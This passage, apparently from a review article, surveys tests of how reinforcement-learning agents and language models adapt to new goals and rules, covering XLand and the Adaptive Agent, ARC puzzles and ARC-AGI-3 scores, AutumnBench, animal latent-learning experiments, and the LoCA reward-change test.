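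Najar and colleagues found that turning off the gradient steps in METTA's memory made little difference on Meta-World's ML10 set. On the pushing task in ML1, however, success in the first episode fell sharply, and the agent remained behind the full version even after 25 episodes. When they instead removed the summaries of earlier episodes, success on ML10's test families stayed around 30%. A high ML10 score is therefore mainly evidence that an agent can recognise a kind of task and reuse its skills, while ML1 is a better test of finding a hidden goal.

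Najar and colleagues also tested search in a maze of 7 × 7 cells. The goal is at least ten steps from the start, and the agent receives a reward only when it reaches the goal. It has ten episodes of up to 500 steps each. The table compares METTA with two transformer methods partway through training.

| Measure | METTA | ECET | TrMRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the maze visited | 45% | 25% | 33% |
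| Overlap between successive episodes (1 = the same cells) | 0.79 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Steps until success or the end of the episode | 195 | 427 | 373 |

TrMRL visited the same cells in every episode, even though it often failed to find the goal quickly. Overlap between episodes is a poor measure by itself, because an agent that has found the goal should repeat its route. But METTA also needed far fewer steps, which is good evidence that it made better use of what it had seen.

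In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) trained one large transformer on a fixed dataset covering 209 tasks. The model adapts by adding its recent experience to its input. On new goal positions in Meta-World, it scored 85% without demonstrations, where 0% is the return of a random policy and 100% is that of the policy that supplied the training examples. Meta-World also rewards partial progress, such as grasping an object, so this score is not the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

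Polubarov and colleagues point out that two earlier systems had let the goal move between episodes, which breaks the rules of ML1. An agent cannot use what it learned about the goal's position in one episode if the goal moves before the next. They corrected this, but their model still did worse on ML45's new families without demonstrations than with them. They conclude that such models are still limited at exploring, but also cite studies arguing that adapting to ML45's test families is unrealistic without extra information.

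### Generated worlds and the Adaptive Agent

Five test families are a small sample of possible tasks. A program can generate far more than anyone could design by hand. DeepMind's XLand, introduced in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), generates three-dimensional worlds and the games that agents play in them. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) extended XLand with rules about objects. For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come near each other. The extended version has more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks.

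The Adaptive Agent (AdA) receives the goal in coded form. The designers can hide some or all of the rules, so the goal may require a purple cube while the rule for making one is hidden. Strictly speaking, this tests whether an agent can discover hidden dynamics rather than a hidden goal. The procedure is otherwise the same as in the other tests: the agent gets several attempts at one task and keeps its memory between them.

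AdA is similar to RL² but much larger, and it uses a transformer as its memory. The main single-player version trained for 100 billion steps on tasks from a pool of 25 billion. An automatic curriculum chose tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent at that point. The agent had one to six attempts at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds.

Bauer and colleagues then tested the agent on 1,000 new tasks from the same generator, allowing up to 13 attempts. They scored only the last attempt, so the agent could experiment in earlier ones without lowering its score. They divided this score by that of a copy fine-tuned on the test tasks, which served as the upper benchmark. With more attempts, the agent improved on over 80% of the tasks, and the gain from one attempt to two was especially large. Its score with a single attempt matched that of an agent trained only for single attempts,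 so learning to adapt had not worsened its initial performance.

In one handmade task, combining the wrong pair of objects led to a dead end. AdA tried different combinations in its early attempts and, after finding the right one, collected the objects more efficiently. By the eighth attempt, its score was close to the top-line.

Bauer and colleagues also compared AdA with people on 30 handmade tasks. Both improved with practice, and AdA's median score rose at least as steeply as the human players', particularly over the first few attempts. But AdA could not solve some tasks that people solved, including one that required using one object to move another, which is very rare in XLand. People also failed some tasks that AdA completed, probably because the controls were difficult. They reported delays in the game too, which may have lowered their scores.

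The comparison is good evidence that AdA can adapt to a new XLand task within minutes. It is a poor measure of how efficiently AdA learns overall, because AdA's 100 billion training steps represent at least a century of play. It also does not show that AdA could adapt as quickly outside XLand.

Further experiments suggest that this ability depended heavily on the training. An agent whose memory was an ordinary recurrent network adapted poorly, and choosing training tasks at random also gave much worse results. Reducing the pool of training tasks from 25 billion to 200 million lowered scores, especially on the tasks where the agent did worst. AdA stopped improving after about 13 attempts, but when Bauer and colleagues trained it with up to 24 attempts and gave it a longer memory, it kept improving over more than 30 minutes of play.

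### Open versions of XLand

DeepMind has not released XLand, and training AdA took about five weeks. *XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduced a faster, open version on a two-dimensional grid. This version normally hides both the rules and the goal from the agent, so it is a better test of whether the agent can discover what to do. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the agent sees only a small area in front of it and receives a single reward at the end if it has met the goal.

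In one task, the agent must put a blue pyramid next to a purple square, which turns them into a red circle. It must then put the red circle next to a green circle. If it puts the purple square next to a yellow circle instead, it can't complete the task until the next attempt. The agent has to learn all this by trying things and remembering the results.

Nikulin and colleagues trained an RL² agent and tested it on 4,096 tasks with 25 attempts at each. Its performance was far from optimal, particularly at the 20th percentile. They recommend that percentile as the main measure because easy tasks dominate the average. The agent did not solve the hardest set of tasks even after a trillion training steps. When they left some types of goal out of training, the agent did much worse on those goals than on goals it had trained on, even in the simplest set.

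The method may be part of the problem, because their agent used the kind of recurrent memory that Bauer and colleagues had found inadequate in XLand. New tasks can also be hard when the agent is told the goal. In a separate experiment, Nikulin and colleagues gave an agent the goal and the rules and trained it on 65,536 tasks. It could solve simple new tasks, but its score at the 20th percentile was close to zero.

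Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2024) released *XLand-100B*, a dataset of complete learning histories for nearly 30,000 XLand-MiniGrid tasks, totaling 100 billion steps. Even with this larger dataset, common methods that learn to adapt from such histories struggled with new tasks.

*Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* reports more encouraging results. Its agent sets its own goals in pretraining. The method estimates how often the agent would reach a goal after several episodes of practice, and avoids goals that are too easy or too hard. Within 20 episodes, the agent reached more than twice as many hidden goals as a random agent or one pretrained with DIAYN. Its average return rose as much as threefold over 30 episodes. But in two of the three sets of tasks, it earned no reward on 60% of the tasks, even in its last ten episodes.

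## Puzzle tests of reusing a learned rule or transformation

Much of what an agent can learn about an environment consists of rules, such as "this switch opens that door" or "this command rotates the picture 90 degrees". The agent should be able to use each rule for many purposes. Some tests therefore give the agent a new puzzle and measure how well it applies operations it already knows or how quickly it works out the ones it needs.

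The AI researcher François Chollet argued for such tests in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, summarises his view of intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, not how skilled it is at any particular task. A program that plays Go better than any person may have needed an enormous amount of practice, and its strength at Go is weak evidence of how fast it would learn another game. On this view, a test should use problems that the agent cannot have practised and should measure how much experience it needs to solve them.

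However, it is hard to guarantee that a problem is new to the agent. A developer can generate millions of similar puzzles and train on them. The foundation believes this happened, deliberately or not, with its first two sets of puzzles. While solving one of these puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the standard code that assigns a number to each colour, although its prompt mentioned neither the code nor the name of the test.

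### Grid puzzles as reinforcement learning

Chollet's original puzzles form the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which the same transformation turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the transformation and apply it to a new grid. One puzzle might require rotating the grid, and another might require rotating it and then turning every red cell blue. A solver that learned rotation from the first puzzle should only need to work out the recolouring in the second.

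Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *ARCLE*, turned these puzzles into reinforcement-learning tasks:

1. The state contains the test grid and a working copy that the agent edits. The answer stays hidden.
2. For each action, the agent chooses one of 35 operations and the cells to which it applies. It can colour, fill, move, rotate, flip, copy and paste cells, resize or clear the grid, and submit its answer.
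3. The agent receives a reward of 1 if it submits a grid that matches the answer exactly, and 0 if even one cell is wrong.

The environment can also start from one of the example pairs, so the agent can practise on the examples before it attempts the test grid.

The number of possible actions makes learning difficult. A 30 × 30 grid has 2⁹⁰⁰ selections of cells, and about 216,000 even if the agent may select only rectangles. An agent that edits at random will almost never earn the reward. In their first experiments, Lee, Kim and colleagues added a penalty for wrong cells, allowed only colouring and showed the agent the answer. Those experiments therefore tested whether an agent could learn to edit a grid without having to discover the transformation.

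ARCLE was also too slow for large experiments. *JaxARC* (2026) introduces a faster environment and argues that the lack of one has held back reinforcement-learning research on ARC, since current methods can need billions of steps.

### Transferring a diagonal flip

*Enhancing Analogical Reasoning in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus via Model-Based RL* (Lee, Sim and colleagues, 2024) reports an early transfer experiment with ARCLE, comparing DreamerV3, a model-based method, with PPO, a model-free one. The experiment reduced ARCLE's 35 operations to five that apply to the whole grid: two rotations, two flips and submit. Only seven of ARC's 400 training puzzles can be solved with these operations, and the experiment used four of them.

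Two of the four puzzles required a diagonal flip, which swaps rows and columns and takes one rotation and one flip. One used 3 × 3 grids and the other square grids of various sizes. Lee, Sim and colleagues expanded each puzzle to 1,000 training examples and 100 test grids, and allowed three submissions per attempt. They trained an agent from scratch for 100,000 steps. To test transfer, they fine-tuned an agent already trained on one of the two puzzles for 50,000 steps on the other. The table gives approximate success rates.

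| Target puzzle | DreamerV3, from nothing | DreamerV3, after the other puzzle | PPO, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal flip, 3 × 3 grids | 100% | 40% | 20% |
| Diagonal flip, various sizes | 40% | Nearly 100% | 20% |

DreamerV3 gained a great deal when it began with the puzzle it could master, and lost as much when the order was reversed. Lee, Sim and colleagues conclude that success on the source puzzle determines how well the agent adapts. They also see the result as evidence that model-based methods reason better by analogy, but the experiment supports this only weakly, because PPO never learned the source puzzle and so had little to transfer.

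The puzzles were also easier than they look. The same three actions (rotate, flip, submit) solve every grid, so the agent did not have to infer anything from examples. Rotations and flips can put a square grid into only eight orientations, so an agent that submitted three different ones at random would be right about 38% of the time, only slightly below DreamerV3's 40%.

Lee, Sim and colleagues left the more interesting questions for later work, including whether an agent that has learned two transformations separately can combine them. Language models, which read the example pairs and write out the answer, have solved most ARC puzzles. On ARC Prize's *Results* page, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scores 98.5% on the original type of puzzle and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set from 2025. These scores do not show whether an agent that learns by editing grids for reward can reuse an operation on a new puzzle.

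### Exploring before the task is known

An ARC puzzle presents all its evidence at the start. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces WorldTest, a protocol in which the agent must gather evidence itself. The agent first explores an environment without reward. It can reset the environment at any time and decides when to stop. It then receives a scored task, usually in an altered version of the environment. It knows from the start what type of task to expect, but not the details.

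AutumnBench applies this protocol to 43 small grid worlds, among them arcade-style games, a simulation of growing plants and the strategy game Nim. Chance affects the results of actions in 17 of them. Each world has three tasks, which makes 129 in total:

- In *planning*, the agent receives a target arrangement for part of the grid and must produce it without resetting. It scores 1 for success and 0 for failure.
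- In *change detection*, one of the world's rules changes partway through, and the agent must identify the step at which this happened. It earns partial credit for a late answer and none for an early one.
- In *masked-frame prediction*, the agent watches a sequence with parts of the picture hidden, and picks the missing part of the last frame from six options.

Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five language models: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and Qwen3-235B. The human score was higher than every model's on all three types of task and in every world. Human performance was near-optimal, according to Warrier and colleagues, but the models often failed.

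The human score for each task is the 80th percentile of the results from the 20 people who attempted it, so it represents someone better than a typical participant. If only five of the 20 completed a planning task, its human score would still be 1. Warrier and colleagues chose this measure because some online participants made little effort. But each model had only one attempt per task, so the comparison probably exaggerates the gap between the models and an ordinary person.

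Differences in exploration help explain the gap. People spent about an eighth of their actions on resets and another eighth on waiting to see what would happen. No model spent more than 7% on the two combined, and Claude never reset the environment in 31 of the 43 worlds. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, which is a sensible way to check the effect of a single change. The models often kept a rule they had learned even when the test contradicted it. Warrier and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that resets improve learning.

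Learning without a reward and using the knowledge later is one of the ten abilities that Meinert and colleagues want in an agent that learns throughout its life. But they would not allow resets, which were part of how people succeeded here. The five models date from 2025, and newer ones have improved so much on similar games that the results are weak evidence about current models.

### Games without instructions

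The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 puzzle games, in March 2026. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The games have no instructions, words or numbers, so the player has to find out how each game works and how to win. Unlike agents in most meta-reinforcement learning tests, the player gets no reward for partial progress. The only reward is reaching the next level.

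Each game has several levels. The first is easy, to introduce the game, and later levels require the player to combine earlier discoveries. *VISTA* (2026), which presents a system for playing these games, explains that a game's levels share basic mechanics but add new objects, layouts or constraints. For example, a player might learn on one level that a switch moves a wall, and later have to use the same switch to trap a moving object.

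Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. So its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person can solve them all.

The score depends on the number of actions the player takes, including those spent exploring. For each completed level,

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

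where a is the agent's number of actions and h is the median number for people who completed that level on their first try. An uncompleted level scores 0. Reasoning and running code between moves do not count as actions. Later levels have more weight: in a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, divided by 15. A game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels that the agent completed.

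An agent that takes twice as many actions as people on all five levels scores 25% on each and 25% overall. If it takes twice as many actions only on the first level and matches people on the other four, it scores (0.25 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) / 15, or 95%. The score therefore strongly rewards carrying discoveries from one level to the next. But it does not isolate this ability, because an agent could also do well on level 4 by quickly working out the rules again. Starting a second copy of the agent at level 4 would help measure the benefit of the earlier levels, but the official score includes no such comparison.

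### Scores on ARC-AGI-3

At the launch, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of the leading language models, 0.50%. The official scores come from 55 games that the foundation keeps private for testing commercial models. By November, the leading models had reached almost the maximum score, as these results from ARC Prize show.

| Model | Listed in 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 92.5% | 7.78% |
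| Claude Opus 5 | July | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 95.8% | 100.00% |

Skill at fixed puzzles does not reliably predict skill at the games. Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small score about two points apart on ARC-AGI-2, which uses fixed puzzles, but about 70 points apart on ARC-AGI-3, which uses games. Some of that difference may come from the test set-up, which the list does not specify.

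A model's score can depend heavily on the *harness*, the software that shows it the game, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize compared two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and the software condenses long conversations. Depending on how much reasoning Astra was set to do, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the Standard harness and between 96.7% and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

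ARC Prize had already faced a dispute about its official harness. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher when it retained its reasoning and condensed old context. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. ARC Prize replied that it used the same set-up for every company's models to keep the comparison fair. It now reports results for both harnesses.

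The Provider Adapter seems better than the Standard harness for measuring transfer between levels. If a harness discards most of what the model worked out on level 1, the model may fail level 2 because of poor note-taking rather than poor transfer. People taking the test could also remember earlier levels. The Standard harness is still useful for comparing models under equal conditions. GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% also came from a provider adapter, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

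The best-known objection to harnesses is that a person who has studied the games can build a strategy into the software, so the score partly measures that person's ingenuity. Researchers at Duke University built a harness around three of the public games. The foundation's paper reports that with this harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one other game but stayed at 0% on another. The Provider Adapter contains no such strategies, so this objection hardly applies to Astra's score of 99.9%.

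With the Provider Adapter and the highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient even after models could finish the games.

Smaller systems can also do fairly well if they keep good records. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on an open model that runs on a single graphics card. The agent tests its ideas in short bursts of actions and saves confirmed rules, rejected rules and reusable scripts to files. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the 2026 ARC Prize competition without training on the test games.

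Low scores on ARC-AGI-3 may also reflect trouble reading the grid. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes text versions of five of the public games, which replace the grid with short strings. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level of all five, although it had scored only 0.40% on the private games at launch. The text versions are not exact copies, because some of the original puzzles are inherently spatial, and the public games are easier than the private ones. Even so, the result suggests that early models could often discover hidden rules when they didn't also have to read a grid. The foundation had argued that perception was not the obstacle, citing the 97.1% score with the Duke harness, but that harness let the model analyse its past observations with Python code, which may have helped it read the grid.

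### Changed goals and changed rules

In ARCLE, the hidden transformation in an ARC puzzle determines which grid earns the reward, so a new transformation is a new goal. The dynamics, which are the effects of the editing operations, stay the same from puzzle to puzzle. Calling the transformation a "rule" can be misleading because it may suggest that the dynamics change.

| Test | What changes | What stays the same |
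|---|---|---|
| ARCLE, between puzzles | The goal | The editing operations |
| DreamerV3 and PPO on diagonal flips | The size of the grid | The transformation and the operations |
| AutumnBench, planning | The goal | The rules of the world |
| AutumnBench, change detection | One rule of the world | The other rules |
| AutumnBench, masked frames | What the agent can see | The rules of the world |
| ARC-AGI-3, between levels | The layout, often with added objects and rules | The basic mechanics |
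| ARC-AGI-3, between games | The goal and the rules | The display and the types of control |

The 43 planning tasks in AutumnBench come closest to the corridor with its reward moved to the other end. The agent explores the world first and then learns its goal, while the rules stay the same. The overall AutumnBench score also includes 86 tasks that test something else. A high score on ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence that a model can learn an unfamiliar game, but much weaker evidence that it can adapt when only the goal changes, because each new game also changes the rules.

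In *Tycho*, Lehmann (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 write programs that simulate each of the 25 public games, and compared several ways of using them. The agent scored 88.49% when it could choose whether to ask for a simulation. It scored 83.07% when the system automatically repaired a program after every wrong prediction, although the repairs made the simulations much more accurate. Lehmann ran each version only once, so the gap of five points may be partly luck, but the more accurate simulations brought no large benefit. Lehmann points out that a program can reproduce every observed move without identifying the objective. With newer models, every version scores at least 98.68% on these games, and the remaining differences are in the number of actions and the cost.

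## Tests that change the reward without saying so

In most of the tests described so far, the agent gets some sign that its goal has changed, even if only the start of a new game. A goal can also change without notice while the agent is working. Suppose a delivery robot earns more for taking parcels to the north depot than to the south depot, and the north depot then cuts its rate below the south depot's. A robot that discovers this at the north depot should choose the south depot on its next trip, wherever that trip begins. It shouldn't need many more badly paid trips north before it switches.

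Psychologists have studied this ability for almost a century in animals, which can't be told that a reward has changed. Their experiments inspired Local Change Adaptation (LoCA), a test for reinforcement-learning agents.

### Experiments with rats and people

In 1930, the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik put three groups of hungry rats through a maze once a day. One group always found food at the end, another never did, and the third found food only from day 11 onward. Macmillan's textbook figure *Latent learning of a maze* shows that the third group performed as well on day 12 as the rats that had found food every day. According to *Tell me why*, a paper on episodic memory, the third group had been learning about the maze all along but had no reason to show it.

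This is *latent learning*, which has no visible effect until a reward makes it useful. Dolan and Dayan (2013) explain in *Goals and Habits in the Brain* that it counted against the view that animals merely strengthen links between situations and responses. Tolman thought that rats form a map of the maze. A plain Q-learning agent would need many rewarded trips to catch up, because each trip carries the value of the food only one step further back from the end of the maze.

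Researchers have looked for latent learning in artificial agents. In *Latent learning* (2025), an agent trains to find 15 objects in each maze and must then find five others, which it has often passed but never had as goals. *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) reports that unrewarded exploration improves language models' performance.

Latent learning shows that an animal can learn without reward, while *outcome devaluation* tests how it chooses after plenty of rewarded practice. A rat first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food less attractive, for example by letting the rat eat its fill, and gives the rat the lever again. Pressing no longer produces food, so the rat cannot discover during the test that a press leads to food it no longer wants. If it presses less, it must have combined what it knew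 about the lever with what it learned separately about the food.

The psychologist Christopher Adams first found the main result, which *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* describes. Rats press less after moderate training but keep pressing after very long training. Dolan and Dayan report the same pattern in people. Psychologists call the first kind of behaviour goal-directed and the second habitual, and many equate these with model-based and model-free learning. A rat might also press less because it is full. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* reports an experiment that controlled for this by feeding mice either the flavour they had earned or a different one. Briefly trained mice pressed less after eating the earned flavour.

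Neither experiment can separate an animal that plans from one that relies on a successor representation, the stored summary of future visits described earlier. Ida Momennejad and colleagues designed an experiment with people in 2017 that can. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* sets out a task of this kind, which works as follows, with made-up rewards:

1. A participant learns two sequences of pictures. A leads to B and then C, which pays 10. D leads to E and then F, which pays 1.
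2. The participant sees only the later parts of the sequences, starting from B and E. In one condition, the rewards have swapped, so C pays 1 and F pays 10. In the other, the paths have swapped, so B leads to F and E leads to C.
3. The participant chooses between starting at A and starting at D.

The right choice changes from A to D in both conditions, but different learners should cope differently.

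| What the learner has stored | Rewards swapped | Paths swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Values of A and D | Still chooses A | Still chooses A |
| Which pictures follow A and D in the long run | Switches to D | Still chooses A |
| Which picture follows each picture | Switches to D | Switches to D |

People adapted better to swapped rewards than to swapped paths, which suggests that they rely partly on something like a successor representation. They may instead plan with a model but update its paths more slowly than its rewards. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* simulates a learner that does this, with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for paths.

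### How the LoCA test works

In *The LoCA Regret*, Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) built a similar test for artificial agents. The environment has two end points, T1 and T2, on opposite sides, and only these give a reward. The dynamics never change.

1. T1 pays 4 and T2 pays 2. The agent trains until it has stopped changing. From most places, its best policy is to go to T1.
2. T1's reward falls to 1. The agent now starts every episode close to T1, beyond a one-way passage. Whatever it does, it sees only the area around T1.
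3. The agent trains again with access to the whole environment. At regular intervals, the tester pauses the learning, starts the agent roughly midway between T1 and T2, and records how often it reaches T2 within a time limit.

The corridor can serve as an example if cell 5 is T1, cell 1 is T2 and the agent cannot move left from cell 4. The table gives the action values for the best policy before and after the change, with γ = 0.9.

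| Cell and action | T1 pays 4 | T1 pays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2, left | 2 | 2 |
| 2, right | 3.24 | 1.62 |
| 3, left | 2.92 | 1.80 |
| 3, right | 3.60 | 0.90 |
| 4, right | 4 | 1 |

The reward changes in only one place, but the best action changes in both cell 2 and cell 3. During the second stage, a Q-learning agent lowers its value for going right from cell 4 from 4 to 1. It never visits cell 3, so its value for going right from that cell remains 3.60. When the tester puts it in cell 3, it heads for T1 as before. A model-based agent has learned that going right from cell 3 leads to cell 4, so it can calculate that the move is now worth 0.90 and go left instead.

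### LoCA regret

Van Seijen and colleagues summarise the third stage in one number, the *LoCA regret*:

LoCA regret = sum over evaluations i of (1 − fᵢ) × training steps between evaluations

where fᵢ is the proportion of episodes that end at T2 in time. If a tester evaluates an agent every 1,000 steps and the proportions are 0, 0.5 and then 1 from there on, the regret is 1,000 + 500 = 1,500 steps. An agent has zero regret only if it goes to T2 in every episode from the first evaluation, before it has any new experience outside the T1 area. An agent that merely relearns fast will have a small regret, but not zero.

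The following results, in thousands of steps, come from a 25 × 4 grid. The middle column shows the regret of agents that learned the second task from scratch.

| Method | From nothing | LoCA regret |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 68.3 | 39.5 |
| Sarsa(λ), which passes each reward back along the recent path | 30.1 | 14.9 |
| Learned model with thorough planning | 7.3 | 0 |
| The same, learning at a tenth of the rate | 78.8 | 0 |
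| Learned model, updating one value per step | 10.3 | 1.7 |

Sarsa(λ) learned the task from scratch in less than half the time the slow model-based learner took, so a comparison of learning speed would have favoured the model-free method. But the slow learner adapted at once when the reward changed, because its model was accurate by then.

A model that predicted five steps ahead learned somewhat faster from scratch than one that predicted a single step, but its LoCA regret was 34,800 steps, compared with 1,700 for the single-step model. The five-step predictions depended on the agent's policy, and the model had learned them while the agent was heading for T1.

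Van Seijen and colleagues also tested MuZero, a model-based method that had achieved the best results on Atari games, on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. T1 was at the top of the hill, and T2 was at the bottom with the car almost still. With its best settings, MuZero had a LoCA regret of 2.2 thousand steps, well below Sarsa(λ)'s 7.3 thousand but still above zero, even though the problem is very simple.

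### A simpler version and four causes of failure

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, dropped the regret measure because it depended on details such as the time limit, and because even a perfect agent sometimes ends up at T1 when movement is partly random. They also doubted that the size of the regret is a good measure of planning, because once an agent can explore the whole environment again, better exploration or a better representation of the state can also speed up its relearning.

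This version of the test needs only the first two stages. The tester evaluates the agent from starting points all over the environment, even in the second stage, when the agent trains only near T1. If the agent's return is close to the best policy's in both stages, it is *adaptive*. If it succeeds only in the first stage, it is non-adaptive, and if it fails in the first, the test is inconclusive. Relearning cannot help an agent pass, because it gets no new experience of the places where it has to change its behaviour. A third stage is still useful for checking whether a method that fails can learn the second task at all.

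Comparing agents only with each other would be misleading here. On the grid, two model-based methods scored below Sarsa(λ) in the second stage, even though Sarsa(λ) had not adapted. It kept walking to T1 and collecting a reward of 1, while the other two mostly went back and forth and collected nothing.

Wan and colleagues then tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, two methods that learn a world model from images. Each controlled a simulated arm with two joints, and the reward depended on which of two targets the tip of the arm was touching. Neither method adapted when the reward changed.

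Both methods train their models on a *replay buffer*, a large store of past experience. When the agent kept this buffer, the old records of T1 giving a reward of 4 outweighed the new ones. In a later experiment of the same kind, DreamerV2's estimate of T1's reward fell only to about 2.5, so T1 still looked better than T2. Wan and colleagues also tried emptying the buffer when the reward changed and refilling it with 50 episodes of random movement. The model then learned T1's new reward but forgot the rewards elsewhere.

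They identified two further causes of failure in simpler methods. Planning fails if it updates only the value of the agent's current state, and they think this partly explains MuZero's result. It also fails if the model's predictions depend on the old policy, as the five-step model's do.

An agent can avoid all four problems. Wan and colleagues modified Dyna, a method that learns a model and uses it to update the values of states the agent is not currently visiting. Their version adapted almost perfectly on Mountain Car, even with random disturbances. It used a linear model in which learning about one region hardly affects the others. When they replaced the linear model with neural networks, the method no longer adapted.

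### Forgetting only what is out of date

An ordinary replay buffer discards its oldest records when it is full, wherever they came from. Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, changed this rule so that a new record replaces an old one from nearby:

1. The agent first moves at random. A network learns from this experience to give similar codes to states that are one action apart.
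2. When the agent makes a new observation, the buffer uses these codes to find the stored records from the same neighbourhood.
3. If the neighbourhood already has its full number of records, the buffer deletes the oldest of them and adds the new one.

In the corridor, the record of T1 giving a reward of 1 would replace the record of it giving 4, and the records from cells 2 and 3 would stay. The agent doesn't need to detect that its task has changed.

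With this buffer, a neural-network version of Dyna adapted both on Mountain Car and in a small grid world with images as input. On Mountain Car, it needed only about 30,000 stored records, while the agent with the best ordinary buffer failed even with 4.5 million. In the grid world, agents with the two largest ordinary buffers came close to the best return for a while, then got worse as records from the rest of the grid dropped out of the buffer. They would have seemed adaptive if the test had ended before that decline.

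PlaNet and DreamerV2 learn from sequences of steps, so Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues could not delete single records. Instead, they erased the outdated rewards and kept the recorded movements, which were still useful because the dynamics had not changed. Both methods then adapted. Unlike tests that penalise forgetting, such as Continual World, this one only requires the agent to do well on the current task, and holding on to the old reward makes it fail.

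The repair's codes come from random exploration, which might never reach important parts of a larger environment, and they would go out of date if the dynamics changed. The arm also needed only about 25 actions to reach a target, so the experiments provide little evidence about adapting over longer distances.

### Noisy rewards and newer world models

*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) introduced two harder versions of the test. LoCA1 adds random noise to every reward, so an unusual reward could be due to chance. LoCA2 also makes the area around T1 slippery in the second stage, which changes the dynamics along with the reward. But the noise is fairly mild. T1's average reward falls by 3, more than four times the noise's standard deviation, so a few visits should be enough to reveal the change.

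Their agent divides the environment into regions with similar rewards and predicts the reward in each region separately. When it receives a reward unlike any it has seen, it discards the old data for that region and retrains only that region's predictor. It adapted much faster than agents with local forgetting in the original test and both new versions. But the agent always settled on the same three regions that the test's designers had in mind (T1, T2 and everywhere else), so the method might have more trouble where rewards vary gradually from place to place.

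Results for newer world models are scarce. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) used DreamerV3, the successor to DreamerV2, to control a small car. The agent needed about 10,000 steps to adapt to a single change in the real car's dynamics and about 40,000 to transfer from a simulated car to the real one. The paper leaves changes of reward to future work. The agent also learned by driving under the new conditions, which LoCA prevents.

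Meinert and colleagues describe a more realistic test of how an agent copes with unannounced changes. In a grid environment called Jelly Bean World, the rewards change on a schedule hidden from the agent, and the world is never reset. The agent, PT-DQN, adds together two estimates of each action's value, one that changes slowly and keeps what is generally true, and one that adjusts quickly to current conditions. Because the agent is free to gather experience under the new rewards, a good score could come from fast relearning rather than transfer.

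*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) proposes a version of outcome devaluation for language-model agents. The experimenter either sets a reward to zero in a separate phase without telling the agent, or tells the agent that the outcome is now worthless. Comparing the two conditions could show whether an agent fails because it missed the change or because it cannot act on it.

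### Is the test too small and artificial?

One objection to LoCA is that real environments rarely have two end points, a one-way passage and a reward that changes in a single place. A method's result on LoCA may therefore not show how useful it is elsewhere. For example, a useful method could fail because of a detail that seldom matters.

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues reply that LoCA is an analytical tool and was never meant as a benchmark. It tests only whether an agent can apply new information to places it has not recently visited, and leaves out other abilities such as exploration. Van Seijen and colleagues compare it to the controlled tasks neuroscientists use to distinguish kinds of learning in people and rodents. They add that the problem doesn't need to be hard, because the test measures how fast a method adapts, not whether it can solve the problem.

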